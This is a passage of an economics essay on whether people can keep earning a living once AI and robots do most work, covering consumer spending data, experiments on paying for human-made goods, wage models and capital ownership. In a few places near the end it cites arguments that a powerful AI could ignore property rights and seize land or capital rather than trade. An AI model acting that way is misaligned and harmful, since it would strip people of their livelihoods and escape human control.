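The formula gives total pay, not pay per person. If a million displaced office workers become piano teachers and buyers spend no more on lessons than before, each teacher earns less.

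### How much the rich consume

Economists agree that rich Americans do a large share of the country's consumer spending, but their estimates of that share differ by a factor of two. Moody's Analytics put the share of the top 10% by income at 45.8% in 2025, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). Moody's had estimated 49.2% before it corrected its method for taxes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the same group's share at 22.9% in 2024.

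Moody's estimates how much each income group saves from Federal Reserve data on wealth and financial flows, then counts the rest of the group's disposable income as spending (Horwich, 2026, *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?*). If a group has $300 billion of disposable income and Moody's estimates that it saved $60 billion, Moody's records $240 billion of spending. If the group actually saved $120 billion, the correct figure is $180 billion.

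The bureau asks households what they bought. People forget some purchases, and those with the highest incomes are the most reluctant to answer. The survey now captures less than 60% of the consumer spending in the national accounts, partly because the two define spending differently.

The economist Antoine Levy pointed out a problem with the Moody's figure. The top 10% receive about half of income before tax, but only 30% to 37% after taxes and transfers. If they have a third of disposable income, they would have to spend a larger share of it than everyone else to account for 45.8% of spending, but people with high incomes usually save more. Using the bureau's figure, they spend about 60% as much of each dollar as other people do, which is more plausible.

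Mark Zandi, the chief economist at Moody's, told Bloomberg that he trusts the upward trend in his figures more than their level. But other measures don't clearly support the trend either. In an experimental government measure that combines the survey with the national accounts, the top 10% accounted for 26.3% of spending in 2000 and 25.7% in 2023. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas used a version of Zandi's method and found that the top 20%'s share rose only from 53% in the 1990s to 57% in the 2020s.

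More recent figures show that richer customers are still spending freely. Xinhua's *Affluent Americans drive retail growth amid high inflation* (2026) reports that spending on American Express cards, whose holders are relatively affluent, rose 8% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Cardholders' restaurant spending rose 9%, which helps waiters and cooks as well as restaurant owners.

None of these figures measures what AI owners consume. The top tenth starts at an income of about $275,000, according to Zandi in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). That group includes surgeons and lawyers who live mainly on their earnings and could lose them to AI. Billionaires hardly appear in the surveys. Horwich says the country's 1,100 or more are surely underrepresented, and that people with valuable assets can borrow against them to spend very heavily while reporting a modest income.

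There seems to be no reliable measure of how much the very richest consume out of what they own. A hypothetical owner of $100 billion that earns 5.5% a year has an income of $5.5 billion. She could live extravagantly by consuming $100 million a year, or 1.8% of that income. If all owners consumed the same share, total wages in the example would fall from 144 to about 9. If they instead consumed 18 cents of each extra dollar, as Fornaro and Wolf's assumptions imply, total wages would be about 86.

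### Whether the rich buy more human work

Richer households seem to spend a larger share of their budgets on other people's work. In *What will be scarce?*, an essay on which jobs could survive automation, Imas reports that Hubmer's study of the labour in supply chains found this in data covering all kinds of consumer spending. The result implies that spending should shift towards human work as a country gets richer.

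The American labour share still fell. In his essay for Forethought, Trammell interprets Hubmer's work as showing that technology has lowered the share by more than changes in demand have raised it. Richer people wanted more labour-intensive goods, but firms kept finding new uses for machines, which reduced the labour in each kind of good.

Imas also reports that in 2022 the top fifth of American households by income spent about 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth, and that the ratio was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

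But not every labour-intensive purchase is a human-provided good. A rich family that renovates its house pays builders because no robot can do the job, and might use robots instead if they could do it. Hubmer's result therefore probably overstates how much the rich would spend on people after full automation.

Workers may also receive less than the assumed 80% of the price. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of American GDP, by Trammell's figures, and wages in the sector come to less than 0.6% of GDP. That puts wages at no more than about 55% of the sector's output, because concert tickets also pay for buildings, land and equipment. A labour share of 55% would reduce total wages in the example from 144 to 82.

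### Imas's relational sector

Imas calls the part of the economy that sells human-provided goods the relational sector. Besides concerts and handmade furniture, he includes the work of teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers, trainers and hotel staff, because their attention or presence is part of what the customer pays for. These fields already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States.

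His opening example is Starbucks. Machines can make coffee cheaply, and the company spent several years automating its cafes and cutting staff. It then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop. Its chief executive said details such as handwritten notes on cups persuaded customers to stay. One company's change of mind is weak evidence, though, since customers may have wanted faster service or comfortable seats.

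The broader argument comes from the history of farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% now. Machines made food cheap, and because people could eat only so much, they spent the savings on other things. Imas cites an estimate by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes account for more than 75% of such shifts between sectors, and changes in relative prices for the rest. He expects AI to make most goods cheap, as machines did with food, and people to spend what they save on one another's attention.

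He writes that the labour share may fall a good deal, but that demand for human attention should keep it well above zero.

Many of these jobs include work that customers don't need a person to do. Imas told Patel that a doctor spends much of the day on insurance forms and calls to drug companies. If patients would pay extra for a person to deliver the diagnosis and offer support, the job would stay in the relational sector even if machines did everything else.

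The sector could then be large while paying much less in wages. Suppose a consultation costs $200, of which $160 pays the doctor and staff. AI takes over the tests and paperwork, and the price falls to $80, including $40 for the doctor to talk to the patient. Labour's share of the price falls from 80% to 50%, and the clinic needs four times as many consultations to pay the same total wages. Counting doctors as relational workers therefore raises the share of spending on human-provided goods but lowers labour's share of the price of those goods.

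Employment also depends on the number of buyers. For 1,100 billionaires to employ 50 million people, each would have to hire about 45,000. They could instead pay a few favourite performers enormous sums, which would keep total wages up without helping most workers. The relational sector can employ as many people as it does now only if many households have money to spend.

### What people pay for human work

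Imas and Graelin Mandel ran an experiment in which people bid real money for physical art prints. Some participants learned that a person had made the print and others that AI had. The print was either the only copy or one of 500. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody could guess what the researchers were comparing.

A human-made print was worth 44% more as the only copy than as part of a large run, while an AI-made print was worth 21% more. Imas concludes that people see anything AI made as easy to reproduce, however few copies exist. He told Patel that the number of copies made "no difference" for AI prints, which doesn't match the 21% in his essay.

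These percentages measure only the value of exclusivity, which is part of the premium for human work. Imas told Patel that people valued a single human-made print much more than a single AI-made one, but much of this value disappeared when the artist made 500 copies. The experiment suggests a market for many artists who each sell a few things, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary goods that thousands of people buy.

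A product can be exclusive without involving human work. In an earlier experiment by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people offered roughly twice as much for a product after learning that a random group would not be able to get it. The product was the same, and the participants were anonymous, so nobody could show off. Trammell lists natural beaches, historical artefacts and cleared flight paths for private jets among the things that will stay scarce. An owner who wants what others can't have could buy a beach, and the money would go to the seller.

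Another experiment with real money gave a less encouraging result for workers. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had people design small computer games by instructing an AI coding agent. A language model also designed games, but it sent the same agent only one message and could not test the result. Other participants then stated the most they would pay to play each game for a minute instead of a basic version. A random price decided whether they paid, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

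In the first of three studies, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for games people designed. In a later study, professionals from creative industries did better than amateurs but not as well as the AI.

The researchers told some buyers who had designed each game and didn't tell others. Across the studies, buyers who weren't told offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for human-designed ones, and buyers who were told offered 6.0 cents more, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer didn't help the human-designed games either.

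Conlon and Schwardmann note that the sums were small, the games took only minutes to design, and buyers never got to know the designers. A fan of a particular musician might behave differently. But the experiment directly tested the common hope that a "made by a human" label will persuade people to pay more, and found no sign that it does.

Labels have a much clearer effect on people's opinions of a work than on what they will pay for it. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, who rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had written it or helped write it. None of the methods the researchers tried removed the penalty. Earlier studies found similar effects for paintings, music and news headlines, according to a review in *Beauty Is Human* (2026). Research described by ProMarket (2026) found that listeners enjoyed AI-generated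 songs, and even preferred them, but changed their preferences once they learned where the songs came from.

People also do not always act on what they say about prices. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people the start of a short story, labelled as written by either a person or AI, and asked how much money or effort they would give to read the rest. People rated the story lower when it was labelled as AI-written, but they offered just as much and spent just as long reading it. Afterwards, almost 40% said they would have paid less for an AI story (Stuff, 2025).

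How sellers present human work may matter too. Columbia Business School describes experiments with 28 images, half by artists such as Gauguin and Warhol and half by AI in similar styles. People generally couldn't tell which were which, even when they felt sure. The researchers suggest that human artists may be able to protect their prices by clearly distinguishing their work from AI's.

The payments are better evidence about wages than the ratings, but the payment results are mixed. People paid extra for human work in a unique print, but not in a story or a game. None of these experiments involved a nurse, a teacher or a therapist, and Imas's argument depends mostly on jobs like those. The results may not apply to a patient who wants someone to sit by the bed, which is quite different from buying a minute of a computer game.

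Tastes may also change as people get used to AI. Imas was responding to the argument that people will eventually see an AI therapist as the better product when he said that people who prefer human company are more likely to find partners and have children, so evolution should preserve the preference. But evolution takes many generations, and a therapist could lose most of her clients in ten years.

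### New things to buy

Trammell accepts that even a mild taste for human work could, in principle, keep the labour share high. He describes a person's satisfaction as

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the quantity of machine-made goods, and L is the quantity of human-provided goods. N is the most satisfaction that machine-made goods can give, however many of them a person has. N rises when someone invents a good that no amount of the old goods could replace.

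Prices depend on how much buyers want one more unit. In this formula, another machine-made good adds e^(−K/N) and another human-provided good adds e^(−L). The table uses invented quantities and keeps L at 1 because the number of people doesn't grow with the number of machines.

| Machine-made goods (K) | Most satisfaction they can give (N) | Share of spending on human-provided goods |
|---|---|---|
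| 10 | 10 | 9% |
| 50 | 10 | 52% |
| 100 | 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 100 | 1% |

In the hopeful case for workers, machines only make more of the same things. People soon have so many that one more is worth almost nothing to them, so they spend nearly all their money on goods that other people provide. But if inventors also find enough new things for machines to make, human-provided goods fall to 1% of spending.

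Trammell thinks history looks more like the last row. He imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000. Hardly anyone there sings for a living, but the economist reasons that people will get better at producing horses, cheese and yurts until everyone has enough, while a song will still take a singer just as long. The economist therefore predicts that people will one day spend almost all their income on songs.

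A thousand years later, singers' share of spending is still close to zero. People did get more than enough cheese, but they also got new products, such as cars and smartphones, that no number of horses could replace. Trammell expects AI to bring new products faster, because it can design them as well as make them.

Workers as a whole benefited from cars and smartphones because making them took a lot of human work. The next inventions might need none, and the labour share could then fall even if people bought as many songs as before.

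Trammell's modern example is Coca-Cola's original drink, which had more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and now has less than a fifth. The company controls the supply, and many customers want only that drink, but rivals still took most of the market by inventing hundreds of alternatives. Trammell suspects that being human will protect workers about as well as being the original protected Coke.

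Human-provided goods also take up the buyer's time. A play fills an evening that the audience could use for something else, and people already spend far more on films than on live theatre. If machine-made entertainment became good enough, many people would turn down even a free human performance. Trammell acknowledges exceptions, such as chess, where people pay more to watch humans than to watch much stronger computers.

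Patel gave an example that supports Imas. The number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, yet computing's share of the economy has fallen, according to research by the economist Chad Jones. Prices dropped faster than people found new uses. Trammell himself described Moore's law, the steady fall in the cost of computing, as the value of computation halving every 18 months. AI may have changed this, since demand for computing now seems to be growing faster than supply.

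Imas objects to the choice of singers because performers are a tiny part of the relational sector, and spending on care and education has grown over the long run. He also thinks the decline of craft workers is weak evidence about the future. Most families bought machine-made shirts because they couldn't afford a tailor, and they might go back to tailors if everything else became cheap enough. Very rich people can buy any machine-made product, yet they still pay for handmade clothes and private chefs.

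Trammell replied in a comment on the essay that the rich have spent more than others on such things since the Dark Ages. Societies have become hundreds of times richer since then without adopting the spending habits of the rich. A medieval lord's budget would be a poor guide to how an American on $40,000 a year spends money today, and the budgets of today's billionaires may be an equally poor guide to how ordinary people will spend in the future.

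The comparison is imperfect because a medieval lord had few machine-made alternatives to his musicians and tailors. The growth of care and education is also ambiguous evidence. Families have paid teachers and nurses partly because nothing else could do the job, so past spending doesn't reveal how much they were paying specifically to have a person do the work.

### What to measure

Researchers could test whether people prefer human service by studying work that machines already do well. In a city with both driverless taxis and human drivers, they could compare what passengers pay for similar trips. If richer passengers switched to driverless cars even when a human driver cost no more, that would count against a general taste for human service. Therapy and tutoring would test Imas's argument better once the machine version was good enough, because company is a larger part of what those customers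 want.

Imas proposes measuring demand for human work one task at a time. Researchers would offer people several versions of a service, such as a medical consultation, at different prices, with a person doing all, some or none of the tasks. The choices would show which tasks people will pay a human to do, and how quickly they switch to a cheaper version as the price difference grows.

The preference for people over AI is best measured with real money, because people's opinions and what they pay can differ widely. *Valuing AI Art*, a registered experiment scheduled for June and July 2026, auctions prints and mugs and tells only some bidders whether a person or AI made the art or poem on them. The winner pays the second-highest bid, so bidders have no reason to offer less than the item is worth to them. Repeating such auctions every few years, and adding home care and lessons, would show whether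 the preference for people was fading.

Testing Trammell's claim about new products requires a comparison over time. Suppose families with a real income of $150,000 spent 30% of it on human-provided goods in 2025. If families with the same real income spent only 20% on them in 2035, new machine-made products would probably be drawing spending away from human-provided goods. If the figure stayed at 30% while average incomes rose, Imas's prediction would look more plausible. Comparing rich and poor families in a single year can't show which of them is right, because both groups of families have the same products to choose from.

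Statisticians would also have to record spending by both wealth and income, as Horwich suggests, and include enough very rich people to estimate how much of their income they consume. Billionaires with a strong taste for human company would still support few jobs if they reinvested 98% of what they earned.

Imas says economists lack even basic data on how demand responds to prices, and that the main American database of the tasks in each job is poor and rarely updated. Patel pointed out the harder problem that nobody can survey people about products that don't exist yet. Once a new machine-made product becomes popular, though, household accounts could show whether its buyers cut back on services from people, such as piano lessons, or on other machine-made products.

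## Whether people could live by trading with one another

If AI systems and their owners bought nothing from other people, those people could still trade with one another. A piano teacher could teach a baker's children, the baker could sell bread, and both could pay a builder to mend a roof. People lived this way before AI, and very few of them sold anything to billionaires. So perhaps they would be no poorer than before.

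The villagers in the trade example traded with one another when the operator across the river wanted nothing they had, and they were no poorer than before. But they also kept their fields, which the operator never tried to buy or rent. A baker in a real town needs flour from somebody's field, an oven, electricity and a recipe, and she has to be free to sell to anyone. The example is reassuring only if AI doesn't take these things away or make them more expensive.

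The baker is least likely to lose her recipe, because an AI company can use it without taking it from her. She is more likely to lose customers. For example, a neighbour could sell a corner of his field to an AI company and spend the money on machine-made bread, which would leave her with one fewer customer and the town with less land.

### Pay tied to the price of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, gives the reassurance a mathematical form. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do any work a person can, given enough computing, and that the supply of computing keeps growing. At any moment computing is still scarce, so a person who does a job frees some of it for other uses. In the long run, this is what the person's wage pays for:

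W = A × CEU

CEU (compute-equivalent units) is the computing needed to replace the person in whichever of their tasks is hardest for a computer. A is the amount one more unit of computing adds to output. If replacing a bookkeeper for a year takes 500 units, and each unit would otherwise add $60 to output, the bookkeeper earns $30,000 that year.

Her pay stays at that level however large the economy grows. If the work of all humans is worth 100 units of computing and machines supply another 100, workers receive half of all income. If machines supply 9,900 units, workers receive 1%. The labour share therefore tends to zero as machines supply more, even though each worker earns as much as before.

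That could be a long way off. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's AI computing at about 10^22 operations a second, so the world's eight billion brains still have thousands of times as much capacity. But a bookkeeper's job may not need a whole brain's worth of computing, in which case the labour share would fall much sooner.

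In this model, Restrepo separates bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality. The economy can't keep growing unless bottleneck work expands, so machines eventually do it, with or without people alongside. Some supplementary work may never pass to machines, but only because people do it for less than the computing would cost. Restrepo applies this even to therapists. He thinks enough computing could make up for the missing human touch, whereas Imas expects customers to keep paying for a person.

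*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* changes one assumption to reflect that some things people do easily, such as moving around and handling objects, are very hard for machines. If physical work takes enough computing, people keep doing it for a long time and the labour share stays above zero. It stays there for good only if machines can never do the work or the supply of computing stops growing.

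### A town without AI

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group will earn at least as much as they did before AI. His proof uses a "no-AGI zone", which can be pictured as a town that doesn't use AI. If the whole workforce produced 100 before AI, then 1% of workers, with the same mix of skills as everyone else, could produce 1 in the town. If AI had pushed their combined pay down to 0.8, an employer could move them there, pay them 0.9 and keep the remaining 0.1. Competing employers would offer more, until pay reached 1.

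The possibility of building the town is enough to hold wages up, even if nobody builds it. But this works only if the town could make everything as efficiently as the whole economy did, despite its smaller scale. That assumption is reasonable for a town of a million people, but much less so for a village, which would struggle to make its own antibiotics efficiently.

The proof also concerns total pay, which can rise while some workers lose. Suppose half the workers together go from earning 60 to 85, and the other half from 40 to 20. The total has risen by 5, but the second group has lost half its income. Restrepo expects losses like this if the pace of automation depends on progress in algorithms. A translator could earn a high wage until AI was able to do the last part of the job, and then the wage would drop at once to the cost of the computing that does the same work.

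Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, found that wages can fall sharply even before machines can do everything. In their model, pay is high while workers are scarce compared with the capital they work with. Past a certain level of automation, one more worker is worth no more than one more machine. Restrepo's result differs partly because his economy starts with no computing or other capital, so his town doesn't need any. A real town would have to pay for ovens, lorries and hospitals.

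### Why cheaper machines usually raise wages

Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, include this equipment and are still optimistic. They compare economies that have had time to adjust to their technology. In the simplest case, with one good and one kind of worker,

wages = output − materials − (r + δ) × K

where K is the value of the equipment, r is the interest rate and δ is the share of the equipment that wears out each year.

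A bakery sells $1 million of bread a year and spends $300,000 on flour. Its equipment is worth $2 million, of which 10% wears out each year, and investors want 5% interest, so the equipment costs another $300,000 a year. Competition leaves no further profit, and ten workers share the remaining $400,000. If a new technique raises output by 10% with the same flour and ovens, the extra $100,000 goes to the workers, who each earn $50,000 instead of $40,000.

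Investors get none of it because anyone can supply another oven for the same 5%. Flour is also available at its usual price. Workers are the only input that nobody can produce more of, so employers who want to expand have to compete for them.

Caselli and Manning find that when there are many goods and many kinds of worker, the average wage rises as long as machines and other investment goods don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Most data show them becoming relatively cheaper. Some workers can still lose, but at least one group must gain, and everyone gains if people can move freely between occupations. In the version published in 2019, Caselli and Manning are a little more cautious and call a fall in everyone's wages "unlikely".

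They explain what could overturn the result. New technology might help firms raise prices further above their costs. It might also need a scarce material, such as a rare earth, whose owners would then collect the gains. And if robots became identical to people, labour would no longer be scarce. Wages would fall to zero, but so would all prices, in what they call an economy of "total abundance". That would require robots that use nothing scarce, but real robots need metals, energy and space.

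A rise in interest rates could hurt workers too. If investors in the bakery came to expect a 12% return instead of 5%, its equipment would cost $440,000 a year. Even with the better technique, only $360,000 would be left for wages, or $36,000 per worker. Caselli and Manning saw no clear reason why technology would raise interest rates, but robots could do so by offering investors a higher return than ovens do.

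A small model in the discussion under the essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history* shows how this might work. Total output is

Y = A_h L^α K_h^(1−α) + A_r K_r

where K_h is the equipment that people use, K_r is the robots that need no people, L is the number of workers, and A_h and A_r measure how good each technology is. Investors move their money until both kinds of capital earn the same. With α at two-thirds, if robots become twice as productive and people's equipment gets no better, each worker ends up with 65% less equipment and 29% less pay. To keep wages steady, the technology that people use has to improve a third as fast as the robots do.

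A baker who owns her oven doesn't face this problem, at least until she has to replace the oven. She might earn more by selling it and buying shares in a robot company, but nobody can make her sell.

### When a machine wants the same hectare

Land is a harder problem than ovens because nobody can make much more of it. A person farming a hectare by hand might grow 1 unit of food a year, just enough to feed her, and pay almost no rent because land is plentiful. A company then discovers that with machines it could earn the equivalent of 3 units of food a year from the hectare, after every cost except the land. Other companies discover the same thing, and their bids push the yearly rent up to 2.5 units. The tenant would have to pay two and a half times her harvest to stay.

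| Annual income, in food | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | 1 | 0 |
| Landlord | 0 | 2.5 |
| Machine company | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1 | 3 |

The tenant farms as well as before, and her neighbours may still want what she grows. She has lost her living because the land is worth more to someone else. If she had owned it, she could have kept farming and kept her 1 unit of food, or rented the hectare out for 2.5 and been much better off.

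Restrepo accepts that the no-AGI zone fails in this situation, since the town would have to compete with the AI economy for land and energy. He expects the damage to be limited because AGI would also help expand the supply of both. He adds that wages and the returns to land combined would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". In the table, wages and rent together do rise, from 1 to 2.5. But not everyone owns land in the way that everyone has some labour to sell, so some people would receive no rent.

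Owning the land isn't complete protection either. At an interest rate of 5%, a hectare that could bring in 2.5 units of food a year is worth 50 units. A 1% property tax would take half a unit a year from an owner who kept farming by hand, and she might have to give up the land to pay it.

Korinek and Stiglitz have argued that something similar could happen to workers in general. Once machines can replace labour, growth depends on whatever nobody can produce more of, such as land. Its owners collect the gains, and real wages fall. Housing also becomes more expensive, so even workers whose pay holds steady can become poorer. People might respond by having fewer children long before anyone went hungry. One safeguard would be to give people rights to land or energy that they can't sell, since AI companies could afford to offer prices that most owners would accept.

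Scarce land and electricity also complicate the popular optimistic argument that expensive computing will protect wages. Econlib expects computing to stay expensive because chips are approaching the limits of physics and data centres need land, capital and electricity. The smallest possible transistor gate would allow chips only about 140 times as dense as today's. Expensive computing does keep wages up in Restrepo's model. But if computing is expensive because land and electricity are scarce, AI companies will bid against farmers and bakers for them.

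### Electricity and land prices so far

This bidding has already affected electricity prices in parts of the United States. PJM, which runs the grid in an area from New Jersey to Illinois, pays power stations to be available when demand is high. The price it pays rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for the year to May 2025 to about $270 for the following year. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the second year's $14.7 billion cost to existing and expected data centres.

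These payments are only one part of a household's bill, and the effect elsewhere has been different. A 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that American states where demand for electricity grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price rises. A utility has to maintain its power lines however much electricity it sells, so a large new customer can lower the cost for everyone else while there is spare capacity. Once the grid needs new power stations, the same customer can push prices up.

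The effect on land is strong but local. In Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, developers have paid more than $2 million an acre, while American farmland averages a little over $4,000. No farmer could pay the Loudoun price from crop income. But developers pay it for sites with power lines and fast connections, so it has little effect on the rent of a wheat field in Kansas. Data centres take up little space, but the solar farms that power them could need much more land.

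### What happened to horses

Horses once lost a competition of this kind, and in 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that the role of human workers would shrink as that of horses had. Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* that the railways and the telegraph had seemed to do horses no harm. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, but by 1960 only three million were left.

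*Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes why someone in 1900 might have felt confident that horses would keep their work. After the railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of daily coaches on the route fell from 29 to one within about three years. But railways also created work for horses, because goods and passengers still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The internal combustion engine eventually replaced horses in nearly all their work.

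Comparative advantage didn't save them. In the essay's example, a horse can plough 1 acre a day or move 5 ton-miles of goods (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), and a tractor can plough 5 acres or move 50 ton-miles. A farmer with three acres to plough does best to give one of them to the horse, which frees the tractor to move another 10 ton-miles. If that haulage earns 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse is worth $1 a day. The farmer keeps it if it costs 80 cents a day and gets rid of it if it costs $1.20. (The prices are invented.)

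Tractors made feed cheaper, and the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but horses kept disappearing. Commenters on the essay suggested that other costs, such as stables and the farmer's time, hadn't fallen in the same way. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) supports the point about time, citing official estimates that tractors saved American farmers 940 million hours of field work and another 760 million hours of caring for animals in 1944.

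A farm horse also needed the crops from about three acres, a little more than the tenant's hectare. Olmstead and Rhode found that horses and mules took up 93 million acres of American cropland in 1915 and 5 million in 1960. Farmers used the freed land to grow food and fibre for people. If a horse had owned its three acres, it could have kept living off them whatever the price of tractors.

### How people differ from horses

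The economist Maxwell Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, replies that engines beat horses by roughly the same margin at every task, while AI is far ahead of people at some things and only a little ahead at others. This leaves room for people to specialise. He also points out that farmers, unlike horses, can drive tractors, which is why they still make a living although food has become very cheap.

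These are good reasons to expect human work to keep some value, but Tabarrok accepts that people who specialise might produce so much of the same few things that prices fall faster than output rises. His worst case is a fairly expensive robot with human-like intelligence, which could take many jobs without making the economy much richer. Driving the tractor also helps workers only while a tractor with a driver is worth buying. In the model with two kinds of equipment, investors stop paying for people's tools if robots improve much faster than those tools.

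Another difference is that horses never agreed to trade. A horse's owner decided whether it worked, ate or died. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that the theory of trade compares trading with being left alone, so it applies only to those who can choose to be left alone. The essay discusses the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison with the European settlement of the Americas. Europeans could have gained by trading with the inhabitants, but some could gain more by taking their land. An AI, or an AI's owner, with enough power to ignore property rights would have the same choice.

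Brynjolfsson and McAfee have more confidence in politics. People can own capital, vote and, if a government ignores them for long enough, revolt. The votes against data centres in the 2026 midterm elections are a small example, since local voters can stop AI companies from acquiring land and power lines even if the voters own neither. But if a town turns a data centre away, it may just be built in the next county, where tenants would face the higher rents.

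### Neighbours who can still pay

A nurse earns $40,000 a year looking after people in her town. She pays $12,000 in rent and $3,000 for electricity and heating. If AI companies' demand for land and power tripled both bills, they would come to $45,000, more than she earns. This could happen even if her patients valued her as much as ever and no AI had taken her job.

Even if the nurse owned her home and had enough solar panels on the roof, the higher prices would still affect her through her patients. If half of her income came from renters who now had nothing left after paying the landlord, it would fall by half, to $20,000. The landlord could afford a nurse, but the townspeople started relying on trade with one another because people that wealthy had stopped hiring them.

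In a town where most people owned their homes, fields and tools, she could probably keep her patients and her income. She would then live about as well as she did before AI, but she would not share in the later gains from it. If an AI company developed a drug for her arthritis, she could buy it only if she had something the company wanted, most likely her land.

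## Whether ownership, taxes and transfers could replace wages

If the nurse owned shares in the company that made the arthritis drug, she could buy the drug with her dividends and keep her land. Whether people could live without wages therefore depends on who owns the machines and whether a government taxes the owners and distributes the money.

### The same machines with different owners

In a hypothetical country of 100 people, AI and robots do nearly all the work. After upkeep costs, the machines produce $10 million of goods a year, and all of it goes to their owners as profit.

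| Who owns the machines | Income of each resident owner | Income of each other resident |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 residents equally | $100,000 | (Nobody is left out) |
| Ten residents | About $1 million | About $18,000 if the owners hire people, otherwise nothing |
| Foreigners | (No resident owners) | $15,000 if the country taxes the profits at 15%, otherwise nothing |

The $18,000 figure is based on the assumption that the ten owners spend their money as the AI owners did in the piano teacher example, where wages came to 16% of the owners' income.

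The machines add $10 million to the country's GDP in all three cases, because GDP measures what a country produces, regardless of who owns the machines. If the owners are foreign and pay no tax, the country can export all $10 million of goods each year and receive nothing in return, since the goods are the owners' profit.

### Who owns shares now

American share ownership is closest to the case with ten owners. The wealthiest 1% of households held 54% of the publicly traded shares that households owned in 2023, according to Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century*. The next 9% held 39%, the next 40% held 6%, and the poorer half held 1%. If 100 households with these holdings received a total of $100,000 in dividends, the richest would get $54,000, each of the next nine about $4,300, each of the next forty $150, and each of the poorest fifty $20.

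In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares, and about a quarter have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in housing, which Trammell and Patel consider almost uniquely unsuited to benefit from automation. A house in Kansas City doesn't help anyone make chips, robots or energy, and most of its price isn't for land, since the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

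Shares in AI start-ups are even harder to get. Founders, employees and large private investors own most of them, though a saver can own a little of OpenAI indirectly through Microsoft. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, which would let ordinary savers buy shares, but its structure would give public shareholders almost no control, according to Fortune. They would also be buying after early investors had made large gains.

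### What full automation does to inequality

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that because the rich save more and earn higher returns, inequality tends to grow until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process. Trammell and Patel think this has not been true in the past but probably will be in the future.

Suppose the owners of $1 million of tools earn 10% on them, or $100,000 a year. If they double the number of tools while the number of workers stays the same, many tools lie unused, and the return might fall to 4%, or $80,000. Wages rise because firms are now short of workers. In the past, this limited how much the rich could widen their lead by saving. But if robots can use the extra tools, the return might fall only to 9%, and the owners would earn $180,000.

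Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that full automation could push the coefficient to about 0.95, even if everyone then saved the same share of their income and earned the same return.

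The rich would probably do better than that, because they can pay for good advice and get into private deals. Over 50 years, $10,000 earning 5% a year grows to about $115,000, while $10 million earning 8% grows to about $469 million. The larger fortune goes from 1,000 times the size of the smaller one to more than 4,000 times.

It would also become harder for people and countries with little wealth to catch up. Young people usually build up savings from their wages, and poor countries have grown quickly by importing equipment and know-how that make their workers more productive. Both routes depend on demand for human labor.

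Trammell and Patel therefore want a high, progressive tax on capital, with especially heavy taxes on large inheritances. They want the tax to be global because fast growth makes capital easier to move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes. At an annual return of 5%, the investor would have twice as much in that country as in the other after about eight years. At 100%, this would take about seven months.

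### Objections to the essay

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) doubts that the labour share would fall to zero. For that to happen without people's work becoming worthless, investors would have to keep adding machines forever, however many they already had. But fast progress makes machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want another 3% for waiting, a new machine has to bring in 33% of its price a year to be worth buying. Once returns fall below that, investment only replaces old machines, and capital's share of income might stop at 70% or 80%, which would still be a drastic change for people who live on wages.

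He also argues that workers would end up paying a tax on capital. In the bakery example, investors want a 5% return on $2 million of equipment, and the ten workers share $400,000. If the government takes half of the investors' return, the investors need 10% before tax to keep 5%, so the equipment costs $100,000 more a year and the workers get $300,000. The government could give the workers the $100,000 it collects, but a real bakery would also buy fewer ovens, and wages would then fall by more than the tax brings in.

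This is a good argument against the tax while most people have jobs. It weakens as wages shrink, because people who have already lost their jobs have no wages to lose, and they gain from the payment.

Other critics question whether human ownership would last. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collects several of their replies in *Dos Capital*. Yudkowsky compares relying on property law against superintelligent AI to writing "I OWN YOU" in crayon on an index card and waving it at the sea. Ben Thompson, of the newsletter Stratechery, finds it odd to imagine AI with fantastic abilities that still obeys today's property laws. Mowshowitz expects AI systems to end up with the capital if the law lets them own any.

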